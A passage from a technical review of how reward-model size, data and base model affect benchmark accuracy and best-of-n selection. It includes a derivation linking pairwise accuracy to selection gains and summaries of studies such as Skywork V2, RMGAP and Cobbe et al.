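| Reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPE human votes | RMB best-of-n | Average of seven |
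|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 61.3 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| V2, Qwen3 1.7B | 68.3 | 67.6 | 72.1 | 75.2 |
| V2, Qwen3 4B | 75.5 | 69.5 | 74.9 | 77.8 |
| V2, Qwen3 8B | 78.2 | 70.6 | 76.2 | 79.3 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 1B | 64.3 | 66.6 | 70.6 | 72.3 |
| V2, Llama 3.2 3B | 74.7 | 69.1 | 75.3 | 77.1 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 77.3 | 82.5 | 85.8 |
| Earlier Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 71.8 | 62.2 | 58.7 | 69.1 |
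| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.5 | 64.2 | not given | 73.8 |

The Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 84.1 on RewardBench 2. Three conventional reward models with 70 billion parameters scored between 76.0 and 76.7, and a 72-billion-parameter model that grades against written criteria scored 82.1. The V2 model with 1.7 billion parameters had a higher average than the 70-billion-parameter model in the table, although it scored lower on RewardBench 2.

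Size had a large effect within the V2 series. On RewardBench 2, the Qwen3 models gained 16.9 points from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, or about 4.5 per doubling, and the Llama models gained 19.8 points from 1 to 8 billion, or 6.6 per doubling. These scores mostly measure how often a model picks the best of four responses, so the gains are not comparable with the early pairwise ones. On the human votes, which are pairwise, Qwen3 gained 1.4 points per doubling and Llama gained 3.6. The Llama gain per doubling is twice the early one for summaries, but most of it comes from the step from 3 to 8 billion parameters, where the base model also changes from Llama 3.2 to Llama 3.1.

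The V2 Llama model with 8 billion parameters scores 12.3 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the earlier Skywork model of the same size and Llama generation. Within V2, going from 3 to 8 billion parameters added 9.4 points. The V2 model with 3 billion parameters also beat the earlier one with 8 billion, by 2.9 points. The 12.3 points are not purely an effect of data, because the earlier model and V2 also differ in some training settings.

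The team's experiments suggest that data quality accounts for much of the gain. A reward model trained with 12 million additional uncurated pairs scored no higher on average than one trained only on the small starting set. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to pass the previous best 70-billion-parameter model. In tests of a single round of curation, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points and human checking added 2.3. Labels added 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and 3.2 when they followed the full procedure, with search engines and other tools.

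Larger V2 models were also less easily misled by style. RM-Bench has an easy condition, in which the better response is presented more elaborately, and a hard condition, in which the worse response is. In the easy condition, the Qwen3 models scored between 90% and 93% at every size. In the hard condition, their accuracy rose from 54.8% at 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1% at 8 billion. This agrees with what Wang and colleagues found about style, but size alone is not enough, since the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM model scored 54.0% in the hard condition, slightly below the smallest V2 model.

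Liu and colleagues also plotted best-of-n curves for five tasks with checkable answers. The accuracy of the selected response rose with n for every V2 model on every task, except for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on GPQA. Small size alone does not explain this exception, because the 0.6-billion-parameter model's curve rose on GPQA. The two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, one of which was trained on some additional pairs with reversed labels, had the best curves.

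### Same size, different base model

When trained on the same 26 million pairs, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 5.9 points higher on RewardBench 2 than the 8-billion Qwen3 model. However, the 4-billion Qwen3 model scored slightly higher than the 3-billion Llama model. The choice of base model can therefore matter about as much as doubling the size, and its effect may vary with size.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from 40 chat models of 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters. They used the same small dataset, HelpSteer2, for all of them and searched for the best learning rate for each. They then sorted the models into three size bands (below 3 billion, 3 to 6 billion, and above 6 billion) and compared each with the Llama 3 model in its band, because half of the top 30 entries on the original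 RewardBench leaderboard used that family. The best model in each band beat Llama by 3% to 14%. These are relative gains, so a 14% improvement on a score of 70 would be about 10 points. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models consistently beat their Llama counterparts.

The researchers picked the best model in each band using the same test scores they used to measure its advantage. The top score among a dozen or so models probably includes some luck, which might explain a gain of 3%, at the lower end of that range, but is unlikely to explain one of 14%. The training set was also small, and Ahrabian and colleagues note that larger datasets might change how some models behave.

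They also looked for ways to predict which base model would make the best reward model. Their statistical model started from 33 common benchmarks and training metrics such as size, and kept five predictors: two programming benchmarks, one on toxic language, one on following instructions, and the number of parameters. Size therefore helps with the prediction even when benchmark results are available, but the other four predictors also contribute.

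Training after the initial language-modelling stage can also greatly affect accuracy, even when size and architecture stay the same. A reward model built on the plain Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.9 on RewardBench. One built on a version already trained to imitate good answers scored 84.2, a gain of 11.3 points. Two later training stages, meant to align the model with preferences and improve its mathematics, lowered the score to 81.6 and then 80.2.

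In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used no preference labels. They split mathematical web pages in two and trained reward models to score the true continuation above continuations from other passages. With 11 million tokens of text, a reward model built on Llama 3.2 scored 33.2 on RewardBench 2 at 1 billion parameters and 36.2 at 3 billion. One built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scored 46.2, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 57.0. Tripling the size of the Llama model added 3 points, while switching to a Qwen model of the same size added 10. Part of those 10 points may come from instruction tuning, which the Llama models lacked.

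Training details mattered too. Fan and colleagues measured how much each trained model improved over its own starting point. For the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the peak improvement was 0.8 points when they cut the text only at the ends of sentences and 7.7 points when they allowed mid-sentence cuts. Mid-sentence cuts make the task harder because they produce wrong continuations that are closer to the right one. Increasing the batch size from 8 passages to 32 raised the improvement from 1.0 to 7.7 points.

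In best-of-n tests with up to 32 samples, their 7-billion-parameter reward model brought larger and steadier gains than their 3-billion-parameter one, though the two also come from different model families. The Skywork V2 models usually did even better, but on competition mathematics problems and a test of toxic language, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on web text matched or beat at least one of the Skywork V2 models.

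### When users want different things

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) is a benchmark in which the best response depends on who is asking, whereas in most benchmarks one response is better for everybody. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses that differ in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail. They then wrote four versions of the prompt, each suited to one of the responses. For a question about the meaning of "armed robbery", the versions include a request for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The reward model has to score the matching response highest.

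Zhou and Li tested 24 combinations of model and scoring method, using models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The generative judges either rated each response separately or ranked all four in a list. A "verifier" version used a token's probability as the score.

| Reward model | Parameters | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 | 8B | 70.0% | 49.2% |
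| Qwen3 judge, ranking | 235B | 69.8% | 49.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 judge, ranking | 685B | 67.8% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, verifier | 7B | 66.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, ranking | 7B | 58.2% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3 judge, separate ratings | 235B | 58.1% | 34.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 judge, separate ratings | 685B | 52.5% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, separate ratings | 7B | 43.8% | 20.0% |

The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model did as well as a 235-billion-parameter judge and was far more consistent. When Zhou and Li reworded a prompt without changing its meaning, the Skywork model ranked the four responses in the same order 58% of the time, compared with 16% for the judge.

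Size still helped when the scoring method stayed the same. The 235-billion-parameter Qwen judge had higher pairwise accuracy than the 7-billion one, by 11.5 points for ranking and 14.3 for separate ratings, although it also belongs to a newer generation. The 685-billion DeepSeek judge did worse than the 235-billion Qwen judge with both methods. Changing the method made a bigger difference than size, adding 23 points when the 7-billion judge switched from separate ratings to the verifier method.

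The lowest scores are below chance, probably because Zhou and Li count ties as errors and a judge that rates responses separately will often give two the same rating. Larger models may therefore score higher on separate ratings partly because they produce fewer ties.

RMGAP is also an independent check on the Skywork results. The V2 Llama model, which was far ahead on RewardBench 2, scored 68.0% on RMGAP, behind the Qwen3 version of the same size. Its lead over an earlier Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 was 3.3 points for pairs and 4.6 for best-of-4, compared with 12.3 on RewardBench 2. Better data still helped, but much less than that benchmark suggests.

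A language model wrote all of these preferences, and each prompt describes the preferred style. The benchmark therefore tests whether a reward model can adapt to a stated preference. Real users often don't state their preferences, and they often disagree about the same response to the same prompt. These results don't show whether larger reward models handle either situation better.

### Can repeated verdicts replace parameters?

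A generative judge can produce several verdicts on the same responses, so a small judge could in principle make up for its size by voting. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes this approach for DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own principles and critiques before rating each response, usually on a scale such as 1 to 10. Voting adds up the ratings from k verdicts. The total can take about k times as many values as a single rating, so ties are less common. Because some critiques are biased or poor, a meta reward model can guide the vote.

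Liu and colleagues list scores for another family of judges, J1, built on Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They give scores at each size for a single verdict and for a majority vote over 32 verdicts, which allows a direct comparison between voting and size.

| J1 judge | PPE human votes | PPE checkable answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, one verdict | 60.3 | 59.2 |
| 8B, majority of 32 | 60.6 | 61.9 |
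| 70B, one verdict | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| 70B, majority of 32 | 67.0 | 73.7 |

In this family, a vote over 32 verdicts from the small judge was still much less accurate than one verdict from the large judge. Voting closed 0.3 points of a 6-point gap on human votes, and 2.7 points of a gap of almost 14 on checkable answers.

If every verdict had an independent 60% chance of being right on every pair, a majority of 32 would be right close to 90% of the time. The actual gain was tiny, so the small judge must usually repeat the same mistake on the pairs it gets wrong. Voting removes random errors but not those caused by gaps in the judge's knowledge, and it makes the result worse on pairs where more than half of the verdicts are wrong.

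A smaller judge with voting can match a larger one from another family on human opinion, but in these results it did not match it on correctness. With the meta reward model, the 27-billion-parameter DeepSeek-GRM scored 67.2 on the PPE human votes, about the same as the 70-billion-parameter J1 judge. On checkable answers it scored only 63.2, almost 10 points behind a single verdict from J1. A different way of scoring may also help small judges. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) proposes FLIP, which works backwards from the response instead of asking for a verdict. On RewardBench 2, the paper reports higher accuracy for FLIP than for LLM-as-a-judge methods with every model tested, by margins well beyond the variation between runs.

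Having a judge reason before its verdict is another way to use more computation without adding parameters. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters by using each to train a 4-billion-parameter policy and rating that policy. Among judges that answered immediately, the 14-billion-parameter judge produced the best policy. When judges reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter judge, although larger judges were better overall. The ratings measure trained policies, so these findings may not apply to pairwise accuracy or best-of-n selection.

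### What has to stay the same for size to help

When data, base-model family and recipe stay the same, larger reward models are more accurate with few exceptions. In the V2 series, the larger model scored higher in 34 of 35 comparisons between neighbouring sizes (five steps up in size on each of seven benchmarks). The exception was the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs, where the score fell by 3.4 points. In Wang and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments without StackExchange training, the 72-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 7-billion one in 45 of 54 comparisons. It was less accurate in seven, five of them on safety tests and two with the smallest dataset.

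If any of the three changes, the effect of size can disappear or reverse, as it did in the Skywork and RMGAP comparisons. Developers can't use a leaderboard on which all three vary to estimate how much a larger reward model would gain from their own data.

It is also unclear how much a larger model could improve on Skywork's results. Liu and colleagues expected larger base models to do better but stopped at 8 billion parameters because of the cost of training and deployment. The WorldPM results suggest that a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same 26 million pairs would be more accurate, with most of the gain on questions that have checkable answers and only a point or two on human votes.

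## How much should higher accuracy improve the selected response?

Whether an extra point or two of accuracy improves selection depends on which pairs the reward model still gets wrong, and pairwise accuracy doesn't show this. With a few assumptions about the errors, however, accuracy alone is enough to calculate the gain. This calculation is a useful baseline, but real reward models can deviate from it in several ways.

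### The simplest model

For one prompt and one generator, we assume that true quality and the reward model's score are jointly normal across the generator's responses. Both then follow bell curves, and average quality is a linear function of the score. The correlation between quality and score, r, is 0 if the score carries no information about quality and 1 if it tracks quality exactly.

Now take two responses at random. The difference in their scores and the difference in their quality are also jointly normal, with the same correlation r. The reward model orders the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign. In suitable units, the score difference is X and the quality difference is rX + √(1 − r²)·Y, where X and Y are independent standard normal variables. On a graph, the point (X, Y) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The directions in which both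 differences are positive cover an angle of π/2 + arcsin(r), and those in which both are negative cover the same angle. Dividing the total by the full circle, 2π, gives

pairwise accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π,

which is the same as r = sin(π × (accuracy − 1/2)).

The gain from selection takes one more step. A response that scores one standard deviation above the mean has an expected quality r standard deviations above the mean. The highest of n independent scores is, on average, E(n) standard deviations above the mean, where E(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal variables. Therefore

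expected gain = r × σ × E(n),

where σ is the standard deviation of quality among the generator's responses to that prompt. Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, derive the same relation with a constant times √(ln n) in place of E(n). This grows at the right rate for large n, but with their theoretical constant of √2 it gives 2.35 for n = 16, and the exact value is 1.77.

The table shows the predicted gain over a random pick, in standard deviations of quality.

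| Pairwise accuracy | Correlation r | Gain, n = 4 | Gain, n = 16 | Gain, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.61 | 1.04 | 1.38 |
| 75% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.25 | 1.66 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 1.43 | 1.90 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.98 | 1.68 | 2.23 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.77 | 2.34 |

A gain of 1.04 standard deviations puts the expected quality of the selected response at about the 85th percentile of what the generator writes, and a gain of 1.43 puts it at about the 92nd. A perfect selector has r = 1, so a reward model's r is also the share of the largest possible gain it achieves, which is 59% at 70% accuracy. Each further point of accuracy adds less than the last. With 16 samples, going from 70% to 75% adds 0.21 standard deviations, from 75% to 80% adds 0.18, and from 90% to 100% adds only 0.09.

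### What a doubling of parameters would add

In the early experiments, doubling a reward model's parameters added between 0.4 points of accuracy (WebGPT) and 1.8 points (summaries). For a reward model at 70% accuracy that picks from 16 samples, the formula predicts that these accuracy gains would raise the quality of the selected response by about 0.02 and 0.08 standard deviations per doubling. These figures are predictions, not measurements of selected responses.

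Both gains are small compared with the gain from drawing more samples. At 70% accuracy, going from 16 samples to 32 improves the selected response by 0.18 standard deviations. Getting the same improvement with 16 samples would require raising accuracy to about 74%, which takes a little over two doublings of parameters at the steeper slope and more than ten at the flatter one. On the WebGPT slope, going from 760 million to 175 billion parameters would add about 0.14 standard deviations.

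Generating more samples may take much more time than using a larger reward model, though. In one of Zhang and He's tests, a 4-billion-parameter generator needed about 1,500 milliseconds to write a response, and a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model needed 2.3 milliseconds to score it. Doubling the reward model's size would hardly change the total time, whereas doubling n would double it. A reward model much larger than its generator would lose this advantage.

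Label noise has little effect on the gain per doubling. If about one label in six is wrong at random, as agreement rates suggested for summaries and WebGPT, a measured accuracy of 70% corresponds to a real accuracy of about 80%. The predicted gain with 16 samples is then about 1.4 standard deviations instead of 1.04. Correcting for noise also makes the slopes steeper, but at 80% accuracy each extra point of accuracy adds less to the gain. The two effects nearly cancel, so the gains per doubling stay at about 0.02 and 0.08.

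### Does correlation predict the gain?

The formula uses the correlation among responses to a single prompt. The correlation across a whole dataset can be very different because it also reflects score differences between prompts, which *Poolwise* (2026) notes have no effect on best-of-n choices. A reward model that gives high scores to every response to an easy prompt may look well correlated with quality even if it can't tell those responses apart.

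Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how large this effect can be. GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, and Landesberg treated reference scores supplied with the data as the truth. The correlation between GPT-5's ratings and the reference scores was 0.47 across the whole dataset but 0.27 within prompts. Selecting the response GPT-5 rated highest achieved 21% of the gain from perfect selection, fairly close to the 27% that the formula predicts. Landesberg then tested five judges on 500 of the prompts.

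| Judge | Correlation within prompts | Share of the perfect gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.70 | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.47 | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.42 | 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama-3.3-70b | 0.23 | 19% |

The formula is within six percentage points for every judge, which is good for such a crude model. The other half of the calculation, converting accuracy to correlation, worked badly. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings, so 67% of pairs were tied. It ordered 67.6% of the untied pairs correctly, which the arcsine formula converts to a correlation of 0.53, twice the actual one. Counting ties as half right gives an accuracy of 55.2% and a correlation of 0.16, which is too low. When Landesberg asked GPT-5 to compare two responses directly, ties fell from 60% to 4% of pairs, and the share of the perfect best-of-2 gain it captured rose from 21% to 61%. So GPT-5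 could distinguish many responses it had rated the same. Reward models with a scalar head rarely produce ties, so this problem mostly affects generative judges.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, examined 5,000 reward scores for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the scores could be skewed, but the highest ones closely followed a normal curve. This supports using E(n) with the mean and spread fitted to the highest scores. It doesn't show that quality rises with the scores.

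Zhang and He tested that relationship on news headlines written to match a particular user's style. They measured quality by ROUGE, the overlap in wording with the headline the user had written. Average ROUGE rose nearly linearly with the reward model's score, deviating slightly at the extremes.

For answers that are either right or wrong, the formula can give impossible results. If half of a generator's answers are correct, σ is 0.5. With a 75% accurate reward model and 16 samples, the predicted gain is then 0.62, which would make the selected answer correct 112% of the time.

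### Errors among the highest-scored responses

A straight line through all the scores is little help if it bends at the top, because best-of-n selection takes its choices from there. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, express the expected quality of the selected response as

V(n) = ∫ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1,

where u is a response's rank by score, from lowest to highest, and Q(u) is the average true quality at that rank. The formula needs no bell curves. The weight n·uⁿ⁻¹ is the same density that gave the KL divergence of best-of-n, and at n = 64 about half of it lies above the 99th percentile.

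Suppose a reward model is very good, except that the 1% of responses it scores highest are terrible. Only about 2% of random pairs contain one of those responses, so the flaw can lower accuracy on a benchmark of such pairs by at most two points. But best-of-n selects one of those responses whenever the batch contains any, which happens 4% of the time at n = 4, 15% at n = 16 and 47% at n = 64.

Gui and colleagues worked out which errors have this effect when the score equals true quality plus an error and quality has a maximum. If the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to quality, a higher score always implies higher expected quality. If very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, the highest scores can be mostly due to error, and the average quality of the responses with those scores falls back to that of a random response. If errors vary more for bad responses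 than for good ones, the top scores belong mainly to bad responses with large positive errors, and selection can do worse than a random pick even when every error is normally distributed.

In one of their simulations of this last case, quality eventually fell as n grew, even though rank accuracy was 82.8%. Under the joint-normal formula, a reward model with that accuracy would achieve 86% of the gain from a perfect reward model.

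Real reward models gave less cause for concern. Gui and colleagues examined 13 of them on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all on the Python programming test MBPP+, the top eighth of responses by score were worse than average. One of the six involved Nemotron, which has 340 billion parameters, so large size didn't prevent the problem. Picking the best of 32 responses by Nemotron's scores produced a correct program 7.6 percentage points less often than taking a single sample.

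Ordinary rank accuracy also predicted where a limit on n would improve results on held-out prompts, about as well as a measure based only on the top scores. Given one case where the limit helped and one where it didn't, low rank accuracy identified the case where it helped 97.2% of the time. The top-score measure did so 98.3% of the time, a difference that could easily be chance. A reward model can in theory have high rank accuracy and still be unreliable among its highest-scoring responses, but this seems to be rare, at least on these tasks.

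Milder versions may be common, since Bai and colleagues found lower accuracy on pairs of high-scoring replies. Zhang and He trained two reward models on the headline data, one with an extra penalty for misordering high-quality headlines. Both had an overall correlation of 0.916 with ROUGE. When choosing from 30 headlines, the model without the penalty reached a ROUGE of 0.156 and the model with it 0.179, compared with about 0.129 for a random pick. The penalty nearly doubled the gain over a random pick without changing the overall correlation. Part of the reason may be that correlation over the whole dataset is a poor guide to correlation among headlines for the same prompt, which was only about half as high for the better model.

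### Test pairs from several generators

Developers often measure accuracy on pairs of responses written by two different language models. These responses tend to differ more in quality than two responses from the same model, which makes the better one easier to pick.

The joint-normal model shows how much this can inflate accuracy. Suppose a reward model orders 70% of pairs from a single generator correctly. If responses from a mixture of generators vary twice as much in quality and the noise in the scores stays the same, its accuracy on the mixture is 81%. Its gain from 16 samples of the original generator is still 1.04 standard deviations, but using 81% in the formula would give 1.45.

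Landesberg found a large effect of this kind by adding a deliberately unhelpful response to each set of four. GPT-5's accuracy on untied pairs rose from 67.6% to 88.2%, although it was no better at distinguishing the original four. Landesberg also ran a pilot of the usual arrangement, in which all the samples come from one generator. The judge achieved only 2.2% of the gain from perfect selection, but this is weak evidence because the pilot used only 24 prompts.

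An experiment with reward models of the same size shows that the choice of test pairs can even reverse their ranking. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models from the same 2.8-billion-parameter language model. They varied the share of training prompts whose response pairs were sampled from that language model. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with responses from other models. A gold reward model supplied all the labels. The last two columns of the table convert the measured accuracies into predicted gains for n = 16.

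| Training prompts with the generator's own samples | Accuracy on the generator's own samples | Accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs | Predicted gain from own-sample accuracy | Predicted gain from UltraFeedback accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.83 | 1.18 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.75 | 1.28 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.63 | 1.26 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.48 | 1.29 |

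The reward model with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the lowest accuracy on the generator's own samples. If the formula is roughly right, a developer who chose it for its UltraFeedback accuracy would get a little over half the gain from the reward model at the top of the table. The seven-point gap in accuracy on the generator's own samples is also larger than the gain from several doublings of parameters in the early experiments. Using training pairs from that generator may therefore improve selection with fewer resources than using a larger reward model.

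### When the correlation varies between prompts

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Over many prompts with the same spread of quality, the average gain depends on the average correlation, and average accuracy is a biased guide to that correlation. Suppose two reward models both average 70% accuracy, but the first has 70% on every prompt and the second has 90% on half of the prompts and 50% on the rest. The first has a correlation of 0.59 on every prompt, whereas the second averages 0.48, because raising accuracy from 70% to 90% adds less correlation than lowering it from 70% to 50% removes. With 16 samples, the predicted gain is 1.04 standard deviations for the first model and 0.84 for the second.

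On some prompts the correlation can be negative, and more samples then make the choice worse. Zhang and He found this surprisingly often. For five kinds of text, including headlines, scholarly titles and product reviews, they had a language model write candidates in the style of individual users. When one reward model served all users, its scores for scholarly titles were negatively correlated with ROUGE on 46% of queries. To predict the average best-of-n curve, they use an effective correlation,

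r_eff = (1 − α) × [(1 − β)·ρ₊ − β·|ρ₋|].

Here α is the share of users for whom the reward model's correlation with quality is below 0.1. Among the other users' queries, β is the share with a negative correlation, ρ₋ is the average correlation on those queries, and ρ₊ is the average on the rest. For scholarly titles, α was 0.17, β was 0.46, ρ₊ was 0.30 and ρ₋ was −0.26, so r_eff was 0.035. Selection should then achieve 3.5% of the gain from perfect selection, regardless of the number of samples. The formula averages the within-query correlations, counting the first group of users as zero.

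For headlines, perfect selection from 30 candidates raised ROUGE from 0.129 to 0.230. Training a separate reward model for each user to minimise squared error gave an effective correlation of 0.093. That implies a ROUGE of 0.138, close to the observed 0.139. Another version also learned to predict how uncertain each of its scores was, which reduced the influence of unpredictable examples during training. Its effective correlation was 0.467, which implies a ROUGE of 0.176, close to the observed 0.179. Both versions started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter base model, so size does not explain the fivefold difference in effective correlation.

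Over all 15 combinations of task and reward model, the predicted curves differed from the observed ones by 2.9% on average and 8.8% at worst. This is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the errors are percentages of the ROUGE score, not of the gain. Even a flat line would have a small error on a task where selection changes ROUGE only slightly. Zhang and He also fitted the overall scale of the curves to the results of perfect selection, so they tested only whether r_eff gives the right share of the gain from perfect selection.

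The largest error, 8.8%, was for headlines with a single reward model for all users. There r_eff was 0.017, which implies a rise in ROUGE of about 1%. When the error is so much larger than the predicted rise, we can use the formula to predict that selection will have little effect, but not whether it will help or do harm.

### Perfect accuracy and almost perfect accuracy

None of these complications matters at 100% accuracy. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that orders every pair correctly is optimal for best-of-n selection, for any generator and any n. Such a model ranks any n responses in their true order, so the response it scores highest is the best of the batch. No other reward model can select a better response from any batch, so none can do better on average.

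Razin and colleagues also show that a perfectly accurate reward model can still be ineffective for training a policy. Policy-gradient training, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, makes a response more or less likely according to how far its score is from the average. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write, training hardly changes the policy, even if the model ranks them all correctly. They prove that the time needed to raise expected quality by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to v^(−1/3), where v is the variance of the scores. Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long.

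One theorem compares a perfectly accurate reward model with one that gives a single excellent response a far higher score than anything else and ranks all the others in reverse. With ten possible responses, the second model orders at most 9 of the 45 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 20%. Training with the second model can still be much faster, because it keeps making the excellent response more likely, while training with the perfectly accurate model can be arbitrarily slow if its scores are close together. In best-of-n selection, however, the second model would return the worst response from every batch that lacked the excellent one.

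The theorem assumes an idealised policy with a separate adjustable parameter for each response, but the results of an experiment with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy were consistent with it. The researchers compressed the gold reward model's scores without changing their order, so the resulting reward model was still perfectly accurate. It nevertheless raised the gold score significantly more slowly than less accurate reward models did. Best-of-n selection would have made the same choices with the compressed scores as with the originals.

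Although perfect accuracy is optimal for selection, a reward model with 80% accuracy can select a worse response than one with 75%. Sixteen responses form 120 pairs. Suppose one reward model scores the worst response highest, which puts 15 pairs in the wrong order, and misorders nine other pairs. It orders 96 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 80%, but best-of-16 selection returns the worst response. A second reward model scores the best response highest but reverses the order of the bottom eight, which misorders 28 pairs, and swaps two pairs of neighbours in the middle, which misorders two more. It orders 90 pairs correctly, an accuracy of 75%, and selection returns the best response.

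If scores and quality were jointly normal, accuracy would determine their correlation r, and r would determine the gain for every n. The more accurate of two reward models would then always select better responses on average. Real reward models fit this assumption only approximately, so a five-point lead on a benchmark makes better selection likely but doesn't guarantee it.

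## Do larger reward models pick correct answers more often?

Larger reward models usually pick correct answers more often, but a large increase in size may add only a few percentage points. For mathematics reward models from Alibaba's Qwen team, for example, increasing the size from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters added 0.8 to 3.1 points. The gain depends heavily on the model generating the answers, because a reward model can only help on problems where some samples are right and others are wrong.

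### Grade-school mathematics in 2021

Cobbe and colleagues made an early comparison using generators and verifiers of 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all from the GPT-3 family. They tested them on GSM8K, a set of word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They trained each generator for only two passes through about 7,500 training problems, because with more training its solutions became less varied and fewer problems had a correct solution among 100 samples.

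Cobbe and colleagues used a 6-billion-parameter verifier to pick from 100 solutions by a generator of the same size. This system solved slightly more test problems than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model did with a single solution, and they compare the benefit of the verifier to a thirtyfold increase in model size. However, the system needs more computation to answer a problem. A language model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes, so writing and checking 100 solutions with 6-billion-parameter models takes about seven times as much arithmetic as writing one with the 175-billion-parameter model.

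Verifiers trained on only a small set of problems did not help. Cobbe and colleagues believe that such verifiers memorise the answers before they learn what correct reasoning looks like. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6-billion-parameter ones to beat the single-solution baseline. But each verifier in this comparison was paired with a generator of its own size, so the larger generator may explain part of the difference. WebGPT's best-of-n experiments have the same problem, since they also enlarged the generator and the reward model together.

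Cobbe and colleagues separated the effects of generator size and verifier size by pairing a large generator with a small verifier and a small generator with a large verifier. The large generator with the small verifier did significantly better. They suggest that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues to tell one generator's solutions apart, instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. If so, a larger verifier's extra knowledge would have helped little. These models were weak by current standards, and the fine-tuned 6-billion-parameter generator solved only about 21% of problems when given one attempt at each.

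With the 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400 and then fell, probably because a larger batch is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Choosing the answer by a vote among several of the highest-scoring solutions raised accuracy further. Voting worked best with the top three to five of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200.

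### Choosing among answers from two generators

An outcome reward model gives a whole solution one score, while a process reward model scores each step. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained both kinds at 9 billion and 32 billion parameters. They labelled each step of a mathematics solution by having a language model finish the solution from that step several times and recording how often it reached the right answer. The reward models then chose among responses from two generators, GLM4-9B-chat and Llama3-8B-Instruct. The Llama model was a test of generalisation, because the training responses had come from GLM models.

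Best-of-n accuracy rose with size for both kinds of reward model. The tests were MATH-500 (competition problems), GSM8K, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). Drawing more samples usually raised accuracy too, but lowered it in some of the GPQA and LiveCodeBench results. Hou and colleagues suspect that noise in the reward models' scores caused these drops.

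The process reward models were trained with step labels for mathematics only. On MATH-500 they beat the outcome reward models at both 9 billion and 32 billion parameters. On GPQA, the 9-billion-parameter process reward model selected answers very poorly for every generator, while the 32-billion-parameter one did about as well as an outcome reward model. Larger reward models may therefore be better at applying what they have learned to a new subject. The LiveCodeBench results are evidence against this, because the process reward model beat the outcome reward model at 9 billion parameters but not at 32 billion.

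Hou and colleagues also used the outcome reward models to train a 9-billion-parameter policy. The table shows the policy's average score on five benchmarks, which was 50.7 before this training. PPO and GRPO are two reinforcement-learning algorithms.

| Training method | Responses per prompt | 9B reward model | 32B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 4 | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| GRPO | 4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
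| PPO | 16 | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO | 16 | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model added 0.6 to 1.6 points. On reasoning tasks, training with the reward models improved results considerably less than using them for best-of-n selection. On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness, the smaller reward model produced the better policy. *LongR* (2026) found a similar levelling-off when it varied the size of the verifier used to train an 8-billion-parameter policy on long documents. The policy's average score was 34.6 with a verifier of 1.7 billion parameters, 36.2 with 4 billion and 36.8 with 32 billion.

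### What share of the possible gain does selection achieve?

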